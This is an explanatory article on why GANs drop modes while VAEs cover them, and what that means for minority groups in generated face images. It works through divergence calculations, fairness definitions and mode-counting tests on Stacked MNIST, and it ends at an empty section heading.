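# Mode collapse in GANs, mode coverage in VAEs, and the representation of minority groups in generated images

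## GANs, VAEs and what it means to represent a minority group

A generative model of images learns from a collection of pictures to produce new ones that could pass for part of it. Two families of these models are generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, and variational autoencoders (VAEs), introduced by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in 2013. GANs are known for making sharp pictures but tending to lose some of the kinds of picture in their training data, a failure called mode collapse. VAEs are known for making blurrier pictures but tending to keep all the kinds. When the pictures show people, a lost kind may be a group of people, and a minority group seems the most likely to be lost. "Minority" here refers to a group's share of the training images, whatever its share of the population. Women, for example, are about half of humanity but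 a minority in photographs of engineering professors.

### How the models learn

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a latent code, which is a vector of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph from the training set. Each training step updates the discriminator's weights so that it better separates a batch of real images from a batch of generated ones, and updates the generator's weights so that its images get higher estimates from the discriminator. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2016) compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. In theory, training ends when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator can do no better than assign every image a probability of one half. In practice, the two networks often undo each other's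 progress and never reach this point. The generator never receives the training photographs, so all its information about them comes through the discriminator's scores for the images it generates.

A VAE also has two networks, but they share one goal. The encoder takes a training image and outputs a small region of latent codes that could stand for it. The decoder takes a code from that region and rebuilds the image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and codes that stay close to a simple distribution, usually a bell curve. To make a new image, one draws a code from that distribution and runs only the decoder. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that the two rewards together form a lower bound on the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to real images. Training includes reconstructing every image, even the unusual ones, which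 is the intuitive reason to expect a VAE to represent them.

Kingma and Welling's *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) describes GANs and VAEs as complementary. GANs produce images of high perceptual quality but tend to lack "full support" over the data, meaning they cannot produce some kinds of real image at all. VAEs spread their output more widely and score better on likelihood.

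Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, calls diffusion models the driving force of today's best systems. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that was deliberately added to its training images, and it generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. Its training method derives from the VAE's. Both raise a lower bound on the likelihood, but a diffusion model uses many small denoising steps instead of a single decoding.

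### Modes and mode collapse

A mode is a cluster of similar images in the data, such as all the sevens in a set of handwritten digits or one type of face. Researchers often study modes on a toy dataset of points on a plane. *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) describes the standard version, which has eight tight clusters spaced around a circle. A generator that has learned this dataset produces points in all eight clusters. If a generator produces points in only two of them, each point looks correct on its own, but the generator misses three quarters of the data.

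That is partial mode collapse. In complete collapse, the generator makes nearly the same output whatever latent code it receives. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which the generator "produces simply a single sample". Goodfellow reports that complete collapse is rare and partial collapse is common. His examples of partial collapse are batches of images with the same colours or textures, or several views of the same dog. On the toy clusters, a collapsed generator's whole cloud of points can jump from cluster to cluster as the discriminator learns to reject each one in turn, so which modes are missing may depend on when training stops.

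*PacGAN* (2017) notes that the GAN literature has no agreed formal definition of mode collapse and proposes one with two numbers. A generator shows (ε, δ)-mode collapse if some set of images makes up at least a fraction δ of the data but at most a fraction ε of the generator's output. If a group makes up a fifth of the data, a generator that never produces it has δ = 0.2 and ε = 0. A generator that devotes 12 per cent of its output to the group has δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.12, a milder case. By this definition, a group that only becomes rarer has partly collapsed. In the stricter and more common usage, a mode has collapsed only if the generator fails to produce it.

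Mode coverage is the extent to which a model can produce every mode of its training data, however rarely, so it doesn't measure how often each mode appears. *Sample weighting as an explanation for mode collapse in generative adversarial networks* (2020) measures coverage and frequency separately on toy clusters. It assigns each generated point to the nearest cluster, or to "none" if the point lies more than three standard deviations from all of them, and reports the percentage in each category. A cluster with no points is a lost mode, uneven percentages across clusters indicate wrong frequencies, and a high percentage in "none" indicates bad samples. The paper compares two GANs that differ in the generator's loss function, and finds that one drops some of the clusters while the other covers them better and produces them at rates closer to the real ones.

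### From coverage to minorities

In *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs*, Xiao, Kreis and Vahdat (2021) write that GANs are fast and make good images but cover modes poorly, VAEs are fast and cover modes well but make poor images, and diffusion models make good images and cover modes well but generate slowly. They add that coverage matters "for better representing minorities". *Inclusive GAN* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains why GANs can miss minorities. During training, each generated sample moves toward some mode, but modes are not guaranteed a sample, so the unpopular ones end up with none. The paper identifies minority modes as the unpopular ones. Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020), in *Imperfect ImaGANation*, start from a similar hypothesis, that a GAN trained on skewed data will collapse to the majority groups.

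A common argument is that GANs drop rare modes and minority groups are rare modes, so a model with better coverage, such as a VAE or a diffusion model, protects minority groups.

The argument that VAEs protect minority groups that GANs drop can be doubted at each step. GANs tend to drop rare modes, but how strongly a given GAN does so on a given dataset has to be measured. A minority group also may not correspond to a single mode. Clusters in a face dataset may follow pose, lighting or background as much as race or gender, and a group usually spreads over many clusters, so a generator could lose elderly Black women and keep young Black men. Yu and colleagues themselves point out that VAEs can preserve a dataset's bias against minorities, because their objective is to reproduce the frequencies in the data. Whether that counts as protection depends on what protection means.

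### Four meanings of "protect"

The group share of a set of images is the percentage that shows a given group. For any generative model there are two to compare, the training share (in the data) and the generated share (in the output). A third figure, the reference share, comes from outside both: it is the share that someone holds to be right, such as the group's share of a population or an equal split between groups. With these terms, a model might protect a group in any of four senses:

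1. The group appears at all in the generated images.
2. Its generated share equals its training share.
3. Its generated share equals a reference share.
4. Its images are as good as the majority's.

A generator can match its training data perfectly and still under-represent a group. Many face generators train on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a collection of 70,000 face photographs. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) had raters label a random sample of FFHQ, and 4 per cent of the faces were labelled Black. If a generator copied the FFHQ distribution perfectly, about 40 of every 1,000 faces it made would look Black, the same share as in the training data. Yet Maluleke and colleagues call FFHQ under-representative of the global Black population, and the perfect copy would be equally so. Its share of Black faces would also be about eight times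 smaller than under an equal split between their three categories (Black, white, and neither). Better mode coverage cannot help here, since no mode has collapsed. A generator that made Black faces a third of the time would give them an equal share, but it would be a worse model of FFHQ by likelihood.

A group can also be represented in one sense but not another. A model can generate the group in the correct proportion while all its faces are blurred or are variations on one face. The group can also appear but make up a smaller share of the images, for example falling from 4 per cent of the training images to 1 per cent of the generated ones. Researchers call this bias amplification, meaning that the generated share is further from balance than the training share.

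*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) formalizes two of these ideas in a slightly different setting, where a program reconstructs a sharp photograph from a degraded one. The reconstruction may show the person as a member of a different group. PULSE, a GAN-based program, once turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a white man. The paper's first criterion, Proportional Representation, requires each group's share of the outputs to equal its share of the inputs. If the training images replace the inputs, this criterion requires each group's generated share to equal its training share. The second, Representation Demographic Parity, requires members of every group to have the same chance of being reconstructed as members of their own group. This does not apply to a GAN that generates faces from random numbers, because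 its outputs don't correspond to original people, but it does make sense for a VAE's reconstructions.

Jalal and colleagues prove that no program can satisfy both requirements if one group is a majority and the degraded pictures do not perfectly separate it from the rest. In a test with animals, they trained a GAN on a mix of 80 per cent dogs and 20 per cent cats, then shrank 500 dog pictures and 125 cat pictures to 8 by 8 pixels and had two methods restore them.

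| Method | Cats restored as dogs | Dogs restored as cats | Cats among the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 101 of 125 (81%) | 10 of 500 (2%) | 5% |
| Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 (56%) | 59 of 500 (12%) | 18% |

Posterior sampling draws a reconstruction at random, in proportion to how probable each one is given the blurred picture. It nearly preserves the cats' 20 per cent share, so Proportional Representation roughly holds, but an individual cat is still far more likely than an individual dog to be reconstructed as the wrong animal.

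A group can disappear from the outputs even when the model covers it fully, because the step that picks outputs can drop it. Suppose that the prior probability is 80% for dogs and 20% for cats, and that no blurred picture is more than twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. Even for the most cat-like picture, the odds are then 0.8 × 1 to 0.2 × 2, or two to one for "dog". A program that always returns the more probable animal will therefore always return a dog, even if the model can draw cats well.

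Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that none of their definitions measures image quality, so a program could satisfy all of them while drawing every minority face badly. Proportional shares also reflect one moral view, that fairness means treating individuals equally. Someone who thinks historically oppressed groups deserve particular attention will want a different reference share, and no statistical property of the model can settle that disagreement.

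### Counting groups in images

A generated face does not belong to a real person who could report their race or gender, so researchers estimate each group's share of the images from the faces' appearance. They use human raters or an attribute classifier, a separate network that assigns labels such as "female" or "Black".

Jain and colleagues asked raters whether a face had mostly masculine features, mostly feminine features or neither, and whether the skin colour was white, non-white or impossible to tell. They used the majority vote. Maluleke and colleagues asked for the person's race, with "cannot determine" among the options. They call the result perceived race because, they argue, race is a social construct that visual features alone cannot establish. When they tested their raters on 1,000 faces from FairFace, a dataset with race labels, the raters agreed with the labels 76 per cent of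 the time. Confusion was lowest between Black and white, which is one reason Maluleke and colleagues limit their analysis to those two categories.

The choice of categories matters as much as how carefully raters apply them. Jalal and colleagues ask whether South Asians are a separate group or part of a larger Asian group, and prove that no program working from ambiguous images can satisfy Representation Demographic Parity for both groupings at once. They also cite sociological work in which five ways of measuring race led to widely different interpretations of the same data.

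Sample size also limits what we can conclude, especially about whether a group appears at all. In 50 images from the perfect copy of FFHQ, the chance of seeing no Black face is 0.96 to the power of 50, or about 13 per cent, so finding none in a sample of that size is weak evidence of collapse.

Classifiers make it practical to label large samples, but they also make errors. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) reports that measured shares can be considerably wrong even when the classifier is highly accurate. Suppose a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time for both groups. If the true split is 50/50, its mistakes cancel and the measured share is correct. If a group's true share is 4 per cent, the classifier correctly assigns 3.8 per cent of all faces to the group (0.95 × 4) and wrongly assigns another 4.8 per cent (0.05 × 96), so the measured share is 8.6 per cent, more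 than double the true one. If the generator had dropped the group entirely, the measured share would still be 5 per cent.

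## What each training objective does to a group that makes up 5 per cent of the data

In a simplified case, a training set holds faces from two groups that do not overlap, with 95 per cent from a majority and 5 per cent from a minority. If a model draws the faces within each group perfectly, it can only get the share of each group wrong. Comparing the data with the model then means comparing two pairs of numbers, p = (0.95, 0.05) for the data and q for the model, where q = (1, 0) if the model has dropped the minority. Real faces do not divide so neatly, but this simplification makes it possible to calculate exactly how much each training objective penalizes a missing group.

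### The generator's two losses

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, wrote the contest between the generator G and the discriminator D as a single formula:

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image, z a latent code, D(x) the discriminator's probability that x is real, and E an average over many images. The average over real images is high when D scores them close to 1, and the average over generated images is high when D scores them close to 0. Each discriminator update raises V and each generator update lowers it. Only the average over generated images depends on the generator G, so if G never produces a minority face, it never receives a score for one.

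For any given generator, the best possible discriminator gives an image the score

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Once the generator stops producing minority faces, the best possible discriminator gives every minority face a score of 1, since only the real data contain any. It gives every majority face, real or generated, a score of 0.95 / (0.95 + 1), or 0.487. If the generator had kept both groups in the right proportion, every face would score 0.5. The loss of the whole group therefore changes the score the generator receives for its faces only from 0.5 to 0.487. In a batch that is half real and half generated, this discriminator would classify only 52.5 per cent of the faces correctly.

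The KL divergence, KL(a||b), measures the mismatch between two distributions. It is the average of log(a/b) over draws from a, and it is zero only when the two match. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that with the ideal discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between p and q. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of KL(p||m) and KL(q||m), where m = ½p + ½q. It is also zero only when p and q match, so a GAN with networks of unlimited capacity and ideal training would generate every group in its correct proportion.

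In practice, the minimax loss gives the generator little to learn from early in training, because its images are so poor that the discriminator scores them close to 0, where log(1 − D) is almost flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed the non-saturating loss, which trains the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead. They wrote that it leads to the "same fixed point" as the minimax version. It became one of the most widely used GAN losses.

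Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, showed that the minimax and non-saturating losses lead to the same result only if the generator can produce any distribution. Real networks cannot, so the two losses lead to different results. With an ideal discriminator, the gradient of the non-saturating loss is the gradient of exactly one divergence, up to scale. This is KL(½p + ½q || p), where p is the data distribution and q is the generator's, and the paper names it the softened reverse KL. Chu, Blanchet and Glynn (2019), in *Probability Functional Descent*, obtained the ordinary reverse KL, KL(q||p), by adding the minimax and non-saturating losses. The sum is log((1 − D)/D), which equals log(q/p) for an ideal discriminator, and its average over generated images is KL(q||p) by definition.

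### The VAE's lower bound

A VAE's objective starts from likelihood. Write q(x) for the probability (strictly, the density) that the model assigns to an image x. Maximum likelihood training raises the average of log q(x) over the training images, and a line of algebra connects that average to the forward KL divergence:

KL(p||q) = E[log p(x)] − E[log q(x)]

The forward KL divergence from the data to the model is the data's average log-probability under its own distribution minus its average log-likelihood under the model. The first average doesn't depend on the model, so any rise in the second lowers the divergence by the same amount. Maximizing the likelihood of a training set is therefore exactly the same as minimizing the forward KL from that set to the model, as Goodfellow notes in his 2016 tutorial.

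Computing q(x) for a VAE would mean adding up the contributions of every latent code that could have produced x, which is not feasible. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, replaced it with a quantity that is never larger, the evidence lower bound. With "enc" for the encoder, "dec" for the decoder and "prior" for the bell curve that supplies codes for new images, it reads

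log q(x) ≥ E[log dec(x|z)] − KL(enc(z|x) || prior(z))

The reconstruction term, E[log dec(x|z)], averages over codes z that the encoder produces for x and is high when the decoder turns those codes back into something close to x. If the decoder's output is a Gaussian with a fixed spread around a predicted image, this term is the negative squared pixel error, up to a scaling factor and a constant. The KL term measures how much the distribution of codes for x differs from the prior. *Image Modeling* (2026) says its purpose is to stop the model from "cheating" by giving every input its own isolated point.

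In an ideal VAE, the KL term also moves a minority group's share of generated images towards its share of the training data. Suppose the decoder generates minority faces from one region of the code space, and that region holds a fraction r of the prior. The KL term is then at least −log r for a minority face, whose codes lie in the region, and at least −log(1 − r) for a majority face, whose codes lie elsewhere. The minimum for a minority face is 3.0 nats if r is 5 per cent and 6.9 nats if r is 0.1 per cent (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats). If 5 per cent of the training faces are minority faces, the average of these minimums over the training set is smallest when r is also 5 per cent. The codes for new images come from the prior, so r is also the generated share.

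A VAE's training objective penalises poor coverage of a group in proportion to the group's size. Kingma and Welling write the log-likelihood of a dataset as a sum over its images, so each image has equal weight and a 5 per cent group contributes 5 per cent of the terms. In a dataset of 1,000 faces, 50 of them from the minority, a change in the weights that gains 1 nat on every majority face and loses 18 nats on every minority face raises the sum by 950 − 900 = 50 nats, so training would favour it. A model with spare capacity need not make this trade. For a model without it, such a trade raises the sum whenever the loss per minority face is less than 19 times the gain per majority face.

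### The cost of a missing group

If a model never generates the minority group, its forward KL contains the term 0.05 × log(0.05/0), which is infinite. Reverse KL weights each group by its share of the model's output instead of its share of the data, so the minority's term is zero and only log(1/0.95), about 0.051 nats, remains. Dropping the majority and keeping the minority would give a reverse KL of log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. Dropping any small group gives a reverse KL roughly equal to that group's share of the data.

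The two GAN divergences are also small. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.018 nats, and its maximum, when p and q do not overlap, is log 2, or about 0.693. The softened reverse KL is 0.975 × log(0.975/0.95) + 0.025 × log(0.025/0.05), or about 0.008 nats.

The same calculations work for a group that has shrunk without disappearing:

| Minority's generated share | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Softened reverse KL |
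|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5% | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.1% | 0.148 | 0.046 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 0% | infinite | 0.051 | 0.018 | 0.008 |

Small gaps between the columns mean little because they depend on scaling. Shannon and colleagues multiply Jensen-Shannon and the softened reverse KL by four so that all the divergences agree when model and data nearly match. On that scale, dropping the minority gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.071 and a softened reverse KL of 0.032. The important difference between the columns is in the bottom row. Going from one minority face in a thousand to none changes the softened reverse KL by less than 0.0004 nats but raises forward KL from 0.148 to infinity.

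Shannon and colleagues describe this contrast with a pair of tail weights, which measure how steeply a divergence grows for large mismatches. The left weight applies where the model puts far too much probability, and the right weight where it puts far too little. Written as (left, right), the weights are (1, 2) for forward KL, (2, 1) for reverse KL, (1, 1) for Jensen-Shannon and (2, 0) for softened reverse KL. Softened reverse KL therefore has the lowest weight of the four for a missing group, which is a large mismatch on the right, and ties with reverse KL for the highest weight for an unrealistic image, which is a mismatch on the left.

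### A wrong share barely changes the likelihood

Forward KL is infinite when a model leaves a group out entirely, which is the reason to expect likelihood-based models to keep minority groups. But a model can make a group very rare with only a small increase in forward KL, as the table shows. Halving the minority's share raises forward KL by 0.010 nats. Cutting the share from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises it by 0.148 nats per image, or 0.21 bits. Researchers usually quote the likelihood of image models in bits per dimension, and a 64×64 colour image has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 dimensions. The increase is then about 0.00002 bits per dimension, which is too small to show when they round to two decimal places.

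*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows that a model can have a very good likelihood and still produce almost nothing but noise. If a model with an excellent likelihood is mixed with white noise, so that only 1 per cent of samples come from the good model, the mixture still gives every image at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model gave it. The log-likelihood therefore falls by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats. That is a small loss on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 photographs, where the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats. Conversely, a lookup table of training images produces perfect pictures but has a poor likelihood on new ones.

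The argument carries over to groups if a generator of majority faces replaces the white noise. If 1 per cent of samples come from a perfect model and 99 per cent from a model that draws only the majority, the minority's share of generated images is 1 per cent of 5 per cent, or one face in 2,000. The log-likelihood of each minority face falls by 4.61 nats and that of each majority face rises slightly, so the average falls by only 0.18 nats per image. Every sample looks realistic, and the model still formally covers both modes. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) draws a similar conclusion from Theis and colleagues, that likelihood is poor at detecting dropped modes and weak coverage.

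A good likelihood, then, is evidence that a group is not completely absent. It is almost no evidence about the group's share.

### Why GANs drop modes

Every column of the table has its minimum at 5 per cent, so a generator able to draw both groups would do best under any of these divergences by drawing them in the right proportion. The position of the minimum therefore doesn't explain why a GAN drops a group. Researchers have attributed this to the divergence, the order of play between the networks, and the limited size of the discriminator.

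The choice of divergence matters when the generator cannot fit the data. Theis and colleagues illustrated this by fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to data drawn from several. The fit that minimized forward KL spread over all the data and the empty regions between clusters. The fit that minimized Jensen-Shannon divergence matched one cluster well and missed the rest. With a minority group of 5 per cent, a generator trained on reverse KL reaches a lower divergence by dropping the group if keeping it would add more than 0.051 nats through badly drawn faces. Under the softened reverse KL, the threshold is 0.008 nats.

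Shannon and colleagues tested their theory on a similarly small problem. The data were a mixture of two one-dimensional bell curves, one narrow and one wide, but the generator could produce only one bell curve. Minimax training ended close to the minimum of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and non-saturating training ended close to the minimum of the softened reverse KL. This held whether the discriminator was a small trained network or the exact optimum, so in this setting the loss does determine where training ends. Shannon and colleagues argue that the low right tail weight explains why GANs in practice produce good images with little diversity.

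Their own check on a large model is less supportive. They plotted the discriminator's outputs on real and generated faces for StyleGAN, a face generator trained on FFHQ. The discriminator easily told the two apart most of the time, but the plot showed no substantial mode-seeking, which would have appeared as a heavy tail or a separate peak of real images that the model almost never produces. But the plot may be too coarse to show whether a small group is underrepresented. Halving a group's share of the generated faces shifts the ideal output for its faces by only log 2, or 0.69, and that shift would affect only a few per cent of the real images.

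Goodfellow argues that no particular cost function is to blame for mode collapse. He once shared the common belief that GANs make sharp images because of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, GANs trained with a loss that approximates forward KL still made sharp images and selected few modes. Second, GANs often use fewer modes than their capacity would allow, whereas even reverse KL is lowest when the model covers as many modes as it can. The evidence about forward KL comes from inspecting samples, not counting modes, but it counts directly against the idea that a different divergence would cure the problem.

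His alternative explanation concerns the order of "min over G, max over D" in the formula. In the intended order, the generator is optimised against the best possible discriminator for its images. In the reverse order, the generator is optimised against a fixed discriminator, and its best solution is to map every latent code to the one image that currently scores highest, which is complete mode collapse. Actual training updates both networks in small steps, and the procedure does not favour either order. Goodfellow and colleagues had similarly warned in 2014 that training the generator too long without updating the discriminator leads it to map many codes to one image.

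Training with small gradient steps may never converge. Goodfellow's example is a game in which one player chooses x to make the product xy small and the other chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0, but if both players follow their gradients with infinitesimal steps, they circle that point forever. A collapsed generator that jumps from cluster to cluster may be circling in the same way.

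The two-group example suggests why a better divergence might not help. When the minority has vanished, the ideal discriminator gives every majority face the same score, 0.487, so the generator has no gradient to follow, whichever loss is used. The forward KL loss does become infinite, but the infinite term is the average over real images, which does not depend on the generator. By contrast, a VAE computes a reconstruction error for each minority face in the training set and uses it directly to update the decoder's weights. In practice a GAN may keep some gradient, because real discriminators are never ideal and real groups have borderline faces, but no mechanism guarantees it.

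*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proves that a discriminator with n parameters cannot distinguish a large enough random sample of real images from the full distribution by more than a small margin ε. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) gives the number of images needed as of order n log n/ε². A network with n parameters can represent only a limited number of substantially different scoring rules, and with enough images, the average score on the sample is close to the average on the full distribution for all of those rules at once. A generator could therefore reach a near-perfect training result while producing only as many distinct images as that sample contains. More training data would not help the discriminator detect this, because the limit lies in the discriminator's capacity.

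The theorem has limited implications for minority groups, because the collection in its proof is a random sample of real images, and about 5 per cent of it shows the minority. The collection has less variety within each group than the full data, but the groups' shares stay almost the same. For a million parameters and ε = 0.1, the collection's size, n log n/ε², is about 1.4 billion images, leaving out constants. The theorem allows for low diversity but does not predict how diverse a given GAN's images will be.

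A GAN's discriminator gives each image a score between 0 and 1. If the generator replaces the minority with majority faces but otherwise matches the data, only 5 per cent of its images differ from the data. The average scores on real and generated images can therefore differ by at most 0.05, however large the discriminator is. If training stops once the averages are within 0.05 of each other, the group can be entirely absent. Detecting the absence of a 1 per cent group would require a margin below 0.01.

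### Testing the explanations against each other

Each explanation implies a different fix, so testing the fixes is one way to compare the explanations. If the divergence makes GANs drop modes, a loss with a heavier right tail should recover them. Shannon and colleagues suggest trying such a loss early in training but do not test it in their experiments, and Goodfellow's account of GANs trained towards forward KL suggests that it isn't enough.

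If mode collapse comes from the order in which the generator and discriminator are optimised, changing the training procedure should help even when the loss stays the same. Goodfellow describes one such change, the "unrolled" GANs of Metz and colleagues, which compute the generator's gradient as if the discriminator had already taken several further steps in response. This brings training closer to the intended order. Unrolling ten steps or fewer noticeably reduced mode dropping, and on a toy set of clusters the generator found every one. When Goodfellow wrote, nobody had applied the method to a large and varied photograph collection. He also describes a method that lets the discriminator compare each image with the others in its batch, so that it can detect a batch of near-identical faces. This also reduced collapse, which fits the view that an ordinary discriminator misses a lack of variety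 because it scores one image at a time.

If a small discriminator limits the variety of a GAN's output, a larger one should increase it. Arora and Zhang found that it did for faces, up to a point.

The evidence is strongest against the divergence as the sole cause, and the other two explanations could both be true. The divergence still determines how much a generator gains by recovering a lost group, and that gain is tiny for a group that makes up 5 per cent of the data. Instability in training can remove a group of any size, but the objective penalises omitting a large group much more than omitting a small one.

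### How a real VAE falls short of ideal likelihood training

A VAE has no discriminator, so, as Arora and Zhang point out, the theorem about limited discriminators does not apply to it as it stands. VAE training is also not a game in which the networks can move in the wrong order. A VAE's weaknesses come from the gap between the likelihood and what the encoder and decoder can compute.

Kingma and Welling's bound falls short of log q(x) by exactly KL(enc(z|x) || post(z|x)), where "post" is the true distribution of codes that could have produced x. A perfect encoder would close the gap, but the standard VAE's encoder can output only a bell curve for each image, with no correlation between the entries of the code. *Adversarial Variational Bayes* (2017) describes this as very restrictive. According to Goodfellow, a VAE can learn the wrong distribution even with infinite data and perfect optimization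 if its prior or its encoder's family of distributions is too weak. He adds that VAEs with highly flexible priors and encoder families reach bounds close to their own log-likelihoods.

The gap between the bound and the true likelihood may also differ across groups. Kingma and Welling (2019) explain that a VAE uses one encoder network for all images, whereas older methods fitted a separate distribution to each one. If that network describes minority faces less accurately, the bound is looser for them. Training then raises a quantity that understates how well the decoder could represent the minority. Any improvement in the bound for minority faces has a weight of only 5 per cent in the total.

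Forward KL makes a model cover all the data, but a model that is too simple can do so only by also putting probability where there is no data. Suppose the majority is a bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the minority is an identical curve centred at 10, and the model can produce only one bell curve. The maximum likelihood fit has the mean and variance of the data as a whole, which are 0.5 and 5.75. About 78 per cent of its samples fall within three units of the majority's centre and only 0.3 per cent within three units of the minority's. The remaining 22 per cent or so fall near neither and resemble no real data. The model covers the minority but produces it about 15 times too rarely. A VAE is far more flexible than a single bell curve, but images of faces are also far more complicated than the data in this example, so a VAE may have the same problem.

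The same example shows why a real VAE never incurs an infinite penalty for missing a group. A model that fits only the majority still assigns some probability density to a point at 10, though it is smaller than the density at the model's centre by a factor of e to the power of 50. The penalty is about 50 nats for each minority point, or about 2.5 nats averaged over the data. A VAE's Gaussian decoder likewise gives every possible image some probability density, so its penalty is heavy but finite. The size of the penalty depends on how much the minority images differ, pixel by pixel, from those the model already generates.

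A Gaussian decoder produces blur because its best output for a code is the average of all the images the code might represent. Goodfellow gives the example of a network trained on squared error to predict the next frame in a video of a turning head. The network blended the possible positions, and the ears almost vanished. *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (2023) attributes the blur to the latent code having fewer dimensions than the image. This makes perfect reconstruction impossible, so the form of the reconstruction loss determines which features are weighted most heavily.

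Averaging also favours the larger group. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 in majority faces and 0.3 in minority faces, and one code stands for both in the proportions of the data, the decoder's best output is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.775. The error is 0.025 for the majority and 0.475 for the minority, so the reconstructed minority face looks like a slightly altered majority one. The VAE can avoid this by giving the groups separate codes, which adds at least 3.0 nats per minority face to the KL term. That is a small penalty if the groups differ in thousands of pixels, but for a subtle or localized feature the reduction in pixel error may be too small to outweigh it.

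Experts do not agree on what causes the blur in VAE images. *Factor Analysis, Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis, Variational Inference, and Variational Autoencoder* (2021) lists random sampling during training, the use of a lower bound and the simple Gaussian families as possible reasons. Goodfellow no longer thinks the direction of the KL divergence is the cause, since GANs trained towards forward KL still make sharp images. He suggests that the simple form of the VAE's decoder may be responsible. If he is right, a better decoder could make the images sharper without giving up the likelihood objective.

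A VAE's decoder trains on codes that the encoder derives from real images, but *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) notes that new images start from codes drawn from the prior. The KL term pushes the two sets of codes to match, but it competes with the reconstruction term, so the match may be incomplete. Some regions of the prior may then hold codes that no training image produced, and the decoder's output for those codes can be anything.

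This mismatch can lead a VAE to generate too few images of a minority group. If the group's training images all have codes in a region that contains 0.1 per cent of the prior, instead of 5 per cent, the loss rises by log 50, or 3.9 nats, per minority face, and a modest improvement in reconstruction could outweigh that increase. The VAE would then reconstruct minority faces well whenever the encoder supplied their codes, but only one in every thousand new images would show a member of the group.

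## Tests that count modes, on stacked digits and on faces

The two-group example shows how heavily each training objective penalizes losing a group, but researchers have to examine a trained network's output to learn how many modes it has lost. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) reviewed about thirty measures and found no consensus on the best. Two of them test directly for missing modes. One counts the modes a generator produces after training on a dataset with a known number of them. The other, the birthday paradox test, estimates how many different images a generator can make.

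### Stacked digits

Modes are hard to identify in real photographs, so Yu and colleagues began with an artificial dataset, Stacked MNIST. Each image combines three randomly chosen pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, with one in the red channel, one in the green and one in the blue. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible digit combinations, all equally frequent, and each is a mode, such as a red 3 over a green 0 over a blue 7.

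Yu and colleagues made 240,000 training images this way, trained eight methods on them, generated 240,000 new images with each, and sorted the output with a classifier. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (2019) explains how a network with only ten classes can identify a thousand modes. It classifies the digit in each of the three colour channels separately, and the three digits together determine the mode.

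Under the usual rule, which *InfoMax-GAN* (2020) states explicitly, a mode counts as covered if at least one generated image falls in it. This rule is lenient. A perfect generator would put about 240 of the 240,000 images in each mode. A generator that made one mode at a hundredth of that rate would produce 2.4 images of it on average, and would still have a 91 per cent chance of covering it.

Researchers therefore report a second number, the KL divergence from the generated shares of the 1,000 modes to equal shares. This is the reverse KL of the two-group example. A generator that spread its images evenly over k modes and never made the others would score log(1000/k). Any KL value can therefore be converted into an equivalent number of evenly covered modes, 1,000 × e^(−KL), as in the last column here:

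| Method | Modes covered | KL to uniform | Equivalent evenly covered modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGAN | 571 | 1.382 | 251 |
| PacGAN | 908 | 0.638 | 528 |
| VAEGAN | 929 | 0.534 | 586 |
| StyleGAN2 | 940 | 0.424 | 654 |
| ALI | 956 | 0.680 | 507 |
| VEEGAN | 987 | 0.310 | 733 |
| IMLE-GAN | 997 | 0.200 | 819 |

All seven use the StyleGAN2 architecture but train it differently. SNGAN limits how sharply the discriminator's score can change, and PacGAN gives the discriminator several images at once. VAEGAN is a hybrid of a VAE and a GAN. ALI trains an encoder alongside the generator, and its discriminator scores each image together with a latent code. VEEGAN adds a network that recovers the latent code from the image. IMLE-GAN, Yu and colleagues' own method, adds a reconstruction loss.

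ALI covers 16 more modes than StyleGAN2 but spreads its images less evenly. Its KL is 0.680, against 0.424 for StyleGAN2, so its output is as varied as an even spread over 507 modes, compared with 654 for StyleGAN2. The 44 modes that ALI misses account for log(1000/956) = 0.045 of its KL. The rest comes from producing the other modes too often or too rarely.

### How far to trust the counts

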